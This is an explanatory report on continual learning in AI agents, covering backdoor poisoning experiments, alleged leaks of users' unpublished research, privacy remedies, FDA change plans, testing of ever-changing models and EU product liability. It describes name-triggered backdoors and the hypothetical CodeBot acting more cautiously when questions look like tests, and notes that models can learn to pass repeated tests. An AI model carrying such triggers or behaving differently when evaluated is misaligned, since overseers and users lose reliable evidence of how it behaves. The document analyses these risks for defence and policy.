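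The risk to real products is uncertain. Clarke and colleagues mostly trained adapters on two small models, with poison they had made themselves, and in the German experiment a simpler training algorithm removed the effect. Earlier studies they summarise disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. In one, about 250 documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion weights, however much clean data the training set contained. In another, attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the human preference data could not create a backdoor that worked on every prompt. Supplying 5% of ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks would take a huge campaign, but 5% of the building company's invoices is only 500 a year, which one large supplier might send anyway.

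Removing the trigger from the training data would work in principle. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. But the invoice agent needs to know which supplier bills separately for delivery, and it couldn't learn this if suppliers' names were deleted. The building company could instead test each new version of the agent with the name of every supplier it uses. A developer whose model serves thousands of firms would have far more names to try, and the trigger might not be a name.

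## Two disputes over learning from users' unpublished work

Honest users who supply training data also take a risk, because a model that learns from their work could pass some of it to a competitor. In September 2026 a mathematician and a biologist each asked whether this had happened to them. Anthropic and OpenAI both denied it, and no public evidence shows that either company's model learned from the work. The suspicion still led a customer to leave Anthropic and embarrassed OpenAI.

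### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results on closely related equations late the night before. His co-author, Levent Alpöge, works for Anthropic, though the two were collaborating privately. They had worked with several AI models for about a year and put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

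In a statement posted with the results, Buckmaster said OpenAI had begun work only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. OpenAI had solved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, the same route the two had quietly chosen. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI replied that the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

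The unpublished work could have helped OpenAI through a rumour, through someone reading the sessions, or through training. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which helped prompt it to try its new model on all the open ones. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It said it was unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

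Three days later a spokesperson told Australia's ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the denial and asked why it covered only two months. That period includes the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, which was probably their most valuable material, but leaves out most of the year they spent developing their approach. The two statements are compatible, but together they don't rule out some help from older sessions.

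The teams' similar approaches are weak evidence of a leak. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster also credits. OpenAI says it assigned groups of agents to every version of the problem, so they would have tried the version with an outside force anyway. The rumour may have mattered more than any training data, because a company has more reason to spend heavily on a problem it believes someone has just solved, and privacy settings can't prevent that.

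### The enzyme system

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and noticed an unusual pattern around a known enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

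Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had known about the repeating pattern for more than a year without publishing it. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

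Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story (Hunt, 2026), reports that he called the result "essentially the same finding" but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to Anthropic's technical report, the search itself ran without human intervention, while the company's scientists directed the later analysis. The agents could also have found the pattern independently. Earlier studies had described the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

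Mestre nevertheless decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Losing one biologist's subscription matters very little to Anthropic, but a drug company or law firm with the same worry might cancel thousands of subscriptions.

### Why suspicion is hard to disprove

Both complaints became stronger as other people repeated them. Buckmaster had said he did not know whether OpenAI used his data. The next day, the web title of Ferreira's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) attributed to him the claim that OpenAI "scraped" his Codex session. In October, the headline of *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, referred to a claim of a "stolen scientific discovery".

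A customer has almost no way to check. Kilo, a company that makes a coding agent, points out that Buckmaster could only ask OpenAI and hope for a straight answer, because there was no log for him to read. He had to judge from the coincidence itself, and how suspicious a coincidence looks depends on what the supplier normally does with its customers' work:

**chance of a leak = L × m ÷ (L × m + (1 − L) × n)**

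Here L is the customer's estimate, before the coincidence, of the chance of a leak, m is the chance of a matching result if there was a leak, and n is the chance of a match if there wasn't. As an invented example, let m be 90% and n be 30%, since other people are working from the same published ideas. If the supplier has promised not to train on customers' work, L might be 5%, and the match raises the customer's estimate to about 14%. If the supplier trains shared weights on everybody's sessions, L might be 50%, and the match raises the estimate to 75%. A supplier of learning agents would therefore face much stronger suspicion even when it had done nothing wrong.

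The accused company could defend itself by repeating the work with a checkpoint older than the customer's sessions. If the older version also found the result, the sessions were not needed. At Grok 4.6's price of $6 per million tokens written, the 215.6 million tokens of Anthropic's enzyme search would cost at most about $1,300, which is cheap for a company defending its reputation. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes would cost $780,000. If the older version didn't find the result, that would prove little, because it may just be less capable.

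Customers can run their own test by planting a false detail, such as an invented six-digit project code, in their sessions and later asking a new version of the model for it. A model with no access to the code would guess it about once in a million attempts. A model that fails to produce the code could still have learned the ideas in those sessions.

### How a secret passes through shared weights

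Suppose the building company has negotiated an 18% discount from a brick supplier. Its agent processes 200 invoices a year that show the discount. The developer trains one shared model on these sessions and those of its other customers. Knowing the usual discount helps the agent spot a wrong invoice, so training makes the model more likely to answer "18%" whenever the supplier's name comes up.

A rival builder that uses the same agent then asks what discount it should demand from that supplier. The model suggests 18% without opening the building company's files, and it may present the figure as general trade knowledge. This strengthens the rival's negotiating position, and the building company may never find out why it lost an advantage.

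Methods can pass between customers in the same way, and this is harder to detect. If a researcher's sessions show that an unusual approach works, training on them can make the model more likely to try that approach for someone else. The model can do this without reproducing any of the researcher's text, so a search for copied text could find nothing.

A spy could also look for secrets by opening an account and asking thousands of questions about a competitor. If the model's weights are fixed and each customer's memory is separate, the spy has to break into the competitor's account or trick its agent into sending the information out. Once the secret is in shared weights, the spy might be able to reach it from any customer's account.

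### What suppliers' terms allowed

Suppliers have mostly handled this by treating consumers and businesses differently. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, but by default it did not train on data from its business products or from developers who connected their own software to its models. Google used conversations in its Gemini app to improve its models unless users changed a setting, but promised business customers of Workspace, its office software, that it would not train general models on their data without permission.

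Anthropic used to exclude consumers' conversations from training by default. In autumn 2025 it began asking consumers to choose, on a form with permission already switched on, and it continued to exclude business customers. Cursor does not train on the work of users who have Privacy Mode on. Suppliers often change such terms, so a firm with secrets should check the terms in force when it signs a contract.

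The type of account can matter more than the value of the work. A professor who pays for a personal plan comes under the consumer terms, even if the professor's drafts are worth more than most companies' files. A company may well do less than its terms allow, but its customers have to take its word for that. Anthropic's 2025 terms, for example, allowed training on user transcripts with the user's permission, but Anthropic stated that it had not trained Claude on them.

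### Ways to keep customers' secrets apart

A ban on training with business data gives the clearest protection and is easy for a salesperson to explain, but it gives up most of the benefit of shared learning. To be complete, the ban must also cover data derived from the sessions, such as summaries, ratings and new examples that another model has written from them.

Training separate weights for each customer keeps the lessons and stops secrets from passing between companies this way. Adapters make this affordable for more firms. But the separation ends if the developer merges the adapters into the main model, as Patel expects developers to learn to do. Secrets can also pass between colleagues. If a company trains one adapter on both its payroll records and its engineers' work, engineers may be able to find out salaries by asking the model.

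Developers can try to filter out secrets before training on the rest. Software can find names, passwords and account numbers fairly well, but removing Buckmaster's name from a draft would leave the mathematics intact. To recognise an unpublished idea, a filter would have to compare the draft with everything already published and identify what was new. Even a filter that caught 99% of secrets would miss 20 out of 2,000.

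Differential privacy protects records by adding random noise during training, so that no single record can change the result much. It guarantees that including a record multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. With an ε of 0.1 for each session, one session can raise the chance of an outcome by at most about 10.5%. But if a customer discusses the same secret in 300 sessions, the limit rises to e^30, or about ten trillion, which is effectively no protection. The developer can instead apply the guarantee to everything from one customer, but the noise then also hides most of what only that customer could have taught the model.

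Asking for consent lets each customer decide, but secrets often belong to several people. Buckmaster could have agreed to share drafts that Alpöge wanted to keep private, and a law firm's files contain its clients' secrets. Customers also need to know what they are risking when they consent, which is hard when even the developer can't predict what the model will remember. None of these remedies would have stopped the rumour that reached OpenAI.

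### Deleting a lesson

How the agent learned matters because a customer may later change its mind. If the invoice agent keeps a note about the brick supplier's discount, the developer can delete the note and any copies, including summaries that repeat the figure, so that the next session starts without them. An auditor can search the remaining notes to confirm that the figure is gone.

Weights have no line to delete. A simplified training step looks like this:

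**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient**

The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on the latest examples. Training on one invoice changes many weights by tiny amounts. The developer could record those changes and subtract them later, but this would not produce the model it would have had without the invoice, because every later gradient was calculated from weights the invoice had already altered.

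The dependable way to remove an invoice's influence from the model is to go back to a checkpoint from before the invoice was used and repeat all later training without it. If a customer asks for deletion after 90 days and the developer updates the model every five hours, as Cursor did at its fastest, the developer has to repeat 432 updates. A developer with thousands of customers might get a new request before finishing the last one.

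A developer can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion by dividing the training data. If it trains 20 separate models, each on data from a twentieth of its customers, and combines their answers, it has to retrain only the model that used the deleted data. But each model learns from much less data, the developer has to run all 20, and deletion requests from customers in every group would still require retraining all of them. Data used to train an adapter for a single customer is easier to remove, because the developer can delete the whole adapter.

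Developers can also train a model to stop giving a particular answer. This is quicker, but the information may remain in the weights and reappear when someone phrases the question differently. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. A brick discount is not personal data, so the building company would need such a right in its contract. A supplier's promise can be limited. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, a consumer who withdrew permission kept their conversations out of future training, but not out of models already trained.

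### Paying for permission

If continual learning makes customers' work much more valuable, suppliers will have a reason to pay for that work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts discounts, especially on difficult and economically important work, and compares them with Google giving away search. Firms that refused to share their sessions might also lose access to the best models. OpenAI tried a modest version of such discounts in 2025, when it offered some developers free daily tokens in return for sharing their data.

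A firm should accept such an offer if

**discount + value of access to the better model > chance of a leak × loss from a leak**

Suppose the chance of a damaging leak is 1% a year. The building company would lose $50,000 if its rivals learned its prices, so an annual discount of more than $500 would persuade it. A drug company with an unpublished compound worth $200 million would need more than $2 million. Offering every firm the same discount therefore attracts those that would lose little from a leak and misses much of the difficult work that Patel expects laboratories to want most.

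Withholding the best model puts more pressure on the drug company, because faster research could easily be worth $2 million a year to it. The threat is much weaker if another laboratory sells an equally good model without the condition. Judging by their business terms in late 2025, suppliers seem to have still been competing for such customers by promising not to train on customers' data. Patel's prediction depends on learning from use becoming worth more than the sales a supplier would lose.

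Paying people for what their data contributed would be harder. To value Mestre's conversations, Anthropic would have to train one model with them and one without, then compare the two, which costs as much as deleting them properly. A supplier is more likely to pay a flat rate per session, so a biologist who revealed an unpublished discovery would earn the same as one who asked for help with a spreadsheet.

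## Medical devices: permission to change after approval

A supplier can train on a customer's work if the customer consents, but the maker of a medical device also needs a regulator's permission to sell the changed product. A US law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes before the maker makes them. Most makers of AI devices have not used this option, and there is no public sign that any authorised device retrains itself and deploys the result without a person's approval.

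### How a change plan works

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A maker usually has to apply again to change its device significantly. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median review of an AI device authorised in 2024 took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device.

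A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. Under the U.S. Code, a change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

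Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. In its plan, the company says it will retrain the software on new images every six months, and that each version must find at least 90% of the fractures in 1,000 images not used in training. The company also warns that retraining could improve results for children but cause more false alarms in older patients, and explains how it will check for this. A version that finds 91% of the fractures and passes the other checks can go on sale at once.

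FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the first final version of the guidance, recommends that plans contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. The fracture software could learn to read images from a new brand of scanner, but not to look for tumours. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

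These rules allow for continual learning. The 2024 text covers updates that software makes automatically, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals if the plan explains which local conditions justify the differences. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers set boundaries in advance and discuss them with the agency before applying. The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

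### An update to a lung scanner's software

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Telling it apart from more than 200 similar diseases sometimes requires surgery. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update IMVARIA made under that plan. People who work for IMVARIA co-wrote the paper.

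Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software combines the two models' results. If any of that information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets, which were to recognise the disease in more than 30% of patients who had it and to rule it out in more than 80% of those who did not. The plan also required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Both versions then assessed the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed to the training data.

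Version 2 recognised the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the 217 who did not. The figures for version 1 were 34 and 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right in eight of those cases and version 1 in two. A gain this small could be due to chance, but version 2 passed because it only had to show that it was not much worse than version 1.

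Under the plan, IMVARIA did not need a new application or a new clinical study, but the plan also restricted what the company could try. To find out whether age, sex or lung capacity had made the difference, IMVARIA would have needed to build versions the plan did not cover. Cursor, by contrast, only needed to pass its own automated tests before releasing a new version of its coding model.

### How many devices have a plan

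By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three studies have counted how many of these devices have change plans, using different methods.

The broadest study, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Almarie and colleagues instead read the FDA's public summaries of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). The third study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, linked FDA databases up to April 2026. It found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, about 4% of the field's 870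 AI devices.

These results are hard to reconcile. The radiology review found that 22 of its 34 devices were cleared in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years, but Almarie and colleagues counted 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024 alone. Poor records probably explain part of this, because the FDA's database and its device summaries did not match for nine of the 34. Almarie and colleagues also seem to have missed some devices. According to analyses cited by IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list has 253 devices for 2024, and 28 out of 253 would be 11%. By any of these figures, a large majority of AI devices have no plan.

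Nobody appears to have published a count of devices that update themselves. When Robert Califf was the FDA's commissioner, Citeline's *Califf Says US FDA’s Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is ‘Convener'* reported that the hundreds of AI products approved by then had "closed algorithms" that could not change over time. A device could have gained permission for automatic updates since then. But the radiology review found that most planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. Makers can do all of these by hand.

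The devices in these counts also differ from the agents that firms are starting to use elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. The counts therefore show how makers of narrow diagnostic software respond to the rules, but makers of medical agents may respond differently.

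### Why so few makers use one

Dabek and colleagues conclude that there are "unidentified barriers", so any explanation is partly guesswork. Some of the low use is due to timing, because the FDA finished its guidance only in December 2024, when many of the devices in these counts were already on sale. The 22 radiology clearances in 2025 suggest that makers have since become more interested, although Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* predicted that some would wait to see how others fared. Some radiology companies may also have hoped that their devices would be exempted from 510(k) review, which would have made a plan unnecessary. The FDA recently rejected a petition to exempt certain image-reading devices.

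The cost of evidence is another likely reason. A maker has to design a test for each change before it knows whether the change is worth making. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan adds $300,000 to the first application and that a later application for a single change costs $100,000. The plan then saves money only from the fourth change onwards, though it also saves about five months of waiting for each change. A company that expects one update every two years may prefer to apply for each update separately.

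A plan can also delay the device's authorisation. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, which gives a company eager to start selling good reason to withdraw it. An anonymous user replied to Quinn on the Elsmar forum that colleagues had given up after the FDA cut their plans down, and would instead use a shorter type of 510(k) application for each update. One forum post is weak evidence, but studies that count only authorised plans would miss such attempts, so more makers may have wanted a plan than those studies count.

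An ordinary application also lets a company use an improved version of its device as the basis for its next product. A company seeking 510(k) clearance compares its product with an existing device. If that device has been changed under a plan, the law allows comparison only with the version the FDA originally authorised, unless the changed version has been cleared separately.

Liability is a weaker explanation. The penalties for departing from a plan encourage makers to write narrow plans, but a maker without a plan also breaks the law if it makes a significant change without permission. Fear of patient lawsuits might discourage frequent updates, though none of the three counts measured this.

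Hospitals' need for consistent results could be a reason to update rarely, since radiologists, like the building company's clerks, have to relearn a changed system's mistakes. But this explanation has a similar limitation, because it applies equally to updates that go through a new application. Hospitals may also find it hard to keep track of changes. Among devices whose plans covered how to notify users, 70% relied at least partly on new labels or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly, according to Eglovitch.

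The small gain from constant adaptation better explains the lack of self-updating devices. A scarred lung looks much the same from one year to the next, whereas a viewer's interests can change within minutes. Feedback is also slow. In the group used to test Fibresolve, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, and nearly 95% of patients had surgical tissue to confirm the result. A self-updating version would typically get feedback on a case only after seven months. Scanners and the mix of patients at a hospital do change, but a company can deal with that by retraining once or twice a year.

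### When a test goes out of date

A change plan depends on each version staying fixed long enough to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate what happens otherwise. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

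Over six months, CodeBot learns more about attacks from security researchers who have a legitimate reason to discuss them. It also becomes less likely to refuse requests, because it is trained on users' satisfaction and most people who object to a refusal are honest programmers trying to finish a job. It could also learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers, and answer those more cautiously than other questions. The original test results no longer describe the program people are using, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot or decided to release a more dangerous version.

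CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how quickly this would happen. Chan's talk slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, give real examples of small changes with large effects. Training on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. The researcher Jack Morris trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into a "base" model, which continues text instead of behaving like an assistant. Developers made these changes deliberately and in one step, but the examples suggest that a model's test results can become unreliable after it learns only a little.

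### The cost of testing every version

Stephanie Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually. She asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. The first two answers determine the bill if every update needs a full test:

**monthly testing cost = cost per full test × updates per month × separate versions**

In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. The table uses a 30-day month and the invented figure of $1,250 per test from the opening example.

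| Arrangement | Separate versions | Updates per month | Monthly testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated monthly | 1 | 1 | $1,250 |
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1 | 144 | $180,000 |
| 500 company models, updated monthly | 500 | 1 | $625,000 |
| 500 company models, updated daily | 500 | 30 | $18.75 million |
| 500 company models, updated every minute | 500 | 43,200 | $27 billion |

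A full safety test of a leading model, with outside experts trying to make it misbehave, could cost many times more than $1,250. It could also take too long. If a test takes two hours and the model changes every minute, the model will have changed 120 times before the company gets the result.

In Chan's other scenario, half of the world's adults, about three billion people, have a personal assistant that keeps learning about them. If each assistant had its own weights and updated once a month, testing every update would cost $30 million a month even at one cent per test. Assistants that learn through notes would be much cheaper to test, because the supplier could test the shared weights once and then check only what the notes add.

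### Ways to check a model that keeps changing

Cheaper automatic tests would reduce the first term in the formula. Chan suggests probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it works. They detect problems about as well as a second language model would, at a fraction of the cost. She also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic laws the same way day and night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. A tester could look for a planted trigger in the invoice agent the same way, by trying every supplier's name.

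A company could also combine cheap and full tests. If each of the 500 companies ran a $5 automatic test after every daily update and a full test once a month, the total monthly cost would fall from $18.75 million to $700,000. The saving depends on the cheap test catching serious faults. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably not enough alone. A model that is repeatedly given the same tests may also learn to pass them without becoming safer, so testers would need to keep some questions back.

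Another approach is to limit how far a model may move from the tested version and to require a new test when it reaches the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls these limits drift bounds, and the FDA's suggested boundaries for automatic updates are similar. Deciding what to measure is difficult. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so measuring behaviour seems safer, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

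It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the rule lets each update lower that figure by half a percentage point. After 20 updates, the model could refuse only 89% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one originally tested would prevent this. Fibresolve's plan has a similar safeguard, which requires each new version to meet fixed minimum scores as well as come close to its predecessor.

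Restoring an old checkpoint is easy and works whatever went wrong, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the fault, which can take a long time in medicine. If a faulty update made one extra mistake per 100 patients, and a hospital scanned ten patients a day, the software would make about 21 extra mistakes in the 213 days it typically took to confirm a diagnosis in Fibresolve's test group. Restoring the old version would protect later patients but could not undo those mistakes.

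Under Dwarkesh Patel's proposal of monthly or quarterly inspections, most versions would not get a full test. Monthly inspections of the 500 company models would cost $625,000 a month, however often the models updated, and quarterly inspections would cost about a third as much per month. But a fault that appeared at a random time would last about 15 days on average before a monthly inspection, or 45 days before a quarterly one. Inspections therefore suit faults that develop slowly and do limited harm before the next inspection. A model that can approve payments or treatment also needs checks that run all the time.

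Inspectors could save more by testing a random sample. If a tenth of the 500 models shared a fault, a sample of 50 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one faulty model. But it would have only a 10% chance of catching a fault that affected a single company. Inspectors would also need a way to stop companies from restoring a well-behaved checkpoint just before a visit. Unannounced inspections would help, and so would detailed logs of every update, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends.

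Regulators have only begun to address how to monitor medical AI devices in use. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the devices' real-world performance, and Congress has told it to report whether it needs new powers to monitor them. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries of devices with change plans described continuous monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the software.

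## European product liability, American lawsuits and insurers' exclusions

Regulators check medical devices before anyone uses them, but most AI agents can go on sale without such a check. Their makers and users mainly risk having to pay for harm afterwards. New European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, while American courts still apply older law. In both places, the customer usually bears the harm an office agent is most likely to do, such as paying the wrong supplier.

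### What the European rules cover

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to software that first goes on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. An agent released in November 2026 that keeps changing might therefore soon come under the new rules too.

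Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". According to the directive's preamble, quoted in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026), a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A company will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the agent learned the fault by itself.

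The Directive's wording does not limit the learning criterion to generative AI. Izquierdo Grau would add that limit, on the ground that other systems do not change after release. But the ranking models behind social media feeds learn constantly without generating anything, and most chatbots have fixed weights.

Suppose a company sells an agent that runs the gas boiler in a private home. The resident often complains of the cold, and over a winter the agent learns to keep the heating on when a sensor warns of poor ventilation. Carbon monoxide then makes the resident ill. The Directive covers this injury, as well as death, medically recognised psychological damage, damaged property and lost data, but not property or data used for work. Only people, not companies, can claim.

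These limits exclude most of the mistakes office agents make. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster $50,000, the building company has no claim under the Directive. A person whose agent deletes private emails might have a claim, but a person whose agent buys the wrong flight does not, because they have only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the rules don't cover such losses, and reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login details would bear these losses themselves.

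A claim that a chatbot's flattery had worsened someone's mental illness could qualify if the court found the chatbot defective. Lawyers disagree about whether an online chatbot counts as a product. Izquierdo Grau doubts it, partly because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. But Austria's draft law expressly covers software that people use through the internet, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

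### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer is the company that develops the product or sells it under its own name. If a defective component, such as the language model inside the boiler agent, caused the harm, the component's developer is liable too, and the resident can claim the full amount from either company.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates or authorises others to change the product. Nearly every agent that runs on its supplier's servers is therefore still under the supplier's control. A court judges such a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, not just as it was on the day of sale.

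A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. If product safety law does not define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one.

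The building company could therefore be liable as a manufacturer if it retrained an open-weight agent to operate a crane and the crane injured someone. The resident who complained about the cold would presumably not count as a manufacturer, because the boiler company designed its agent to learn from complaints.

These rules give a supplier a reason to be careful about what it lets an agent learn. They also give it a reason to hand over a copy that the supplier cannot update, since it is then less responsible for later changes. That would be a bad result, because the supplier is usually best able to repair the agent. The incentive is limited, since a court could still find that the copy was defective at handover if its way of learning was unsafe.

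Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. OpenClaw may well have qualified when Peter Steinberger gave it away as a hobby project, but a company that sold a product built on it would be liable for that product.

### Defences and evidence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect is due to software or a substantial modification under the manufacturer's control, or to a missing safety update. The boiler company therefore could not defend itself by showing that the agent was safe in October and dangerous by February.

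The manufacturer could still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence seems weak for kinds of fault that researchers have already described, such as an agent learning to satisfy its user at the expense of safety. EU member states can also restrict the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether and Germany will keep it for most products.

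The resident has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

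The version that caused the harm matters, but a learning agent may have replaced it within hours. A company that has overwritten the checkpoint has nothing to disclose, so the penalty for refusing to disclose might not apply, but it also loses its best chance of showing that the agent was safe. A victim generally has ten years from the product's release to sue, and an agent updated every five hours would go through 17,520 versions in that time. Keeping them all would take nearly 12,000 terabytes of storage for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, or about three terabytes if only an adapter changed. If the agent learned through notes, the company could just keep dated copies of the text.

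The ten-year period restarts after a substantial modification. Izquierdo Grau argues that a fixed limit suits products that change throughout their lives badly, and that it is uncertain whether learning alone restarts the period. The answer may depend on the company's risk assessment. Where the Directive's test applies, learning that the company foresaw in that assessment would not count as a substantial modification, so the company has a reason to describe the expected learning broadly.

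### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each of the 27 member states has to put the Directive into its own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws. Of these, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

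Some states will miss the deadline. Wolf Theiss reports that Austria published a draft on 23 October but had not sent a bill to parliament as of the firm's latest update, and that Bulgaria's parliament had not received its draft by 27 November. Victims generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their state has not yet written into national law, so people in some countries may have to wait. Bulgaria plans to apply its law to products released since the deadline, even if parliament passes it later.

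### The AI Act's rules on learning systems

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements before any harm occurs. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, the system's biased outputs become part of the data it later learns from.

Suppose a tool that prices life insurance starts out slightly underestimating how long people in one district live, so it quotes them higher prices. Healthy residents buy elsewhere, while those who are already ill accept, because other insurers would charge them even more. Claims from the district then rise, which appears to confirm the tool's estimate. More data would not correct the error, because the tool's prices affect who buys, and it learns only from the people who do.

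High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must be reassessed after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, *Article 43* of the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the developer documented them at the first assessment, much like the FDA's change plans. The insurance tool's developer could document monthly retraining within a fixed limit on price differences between groups, but not a bias that it did not expect.

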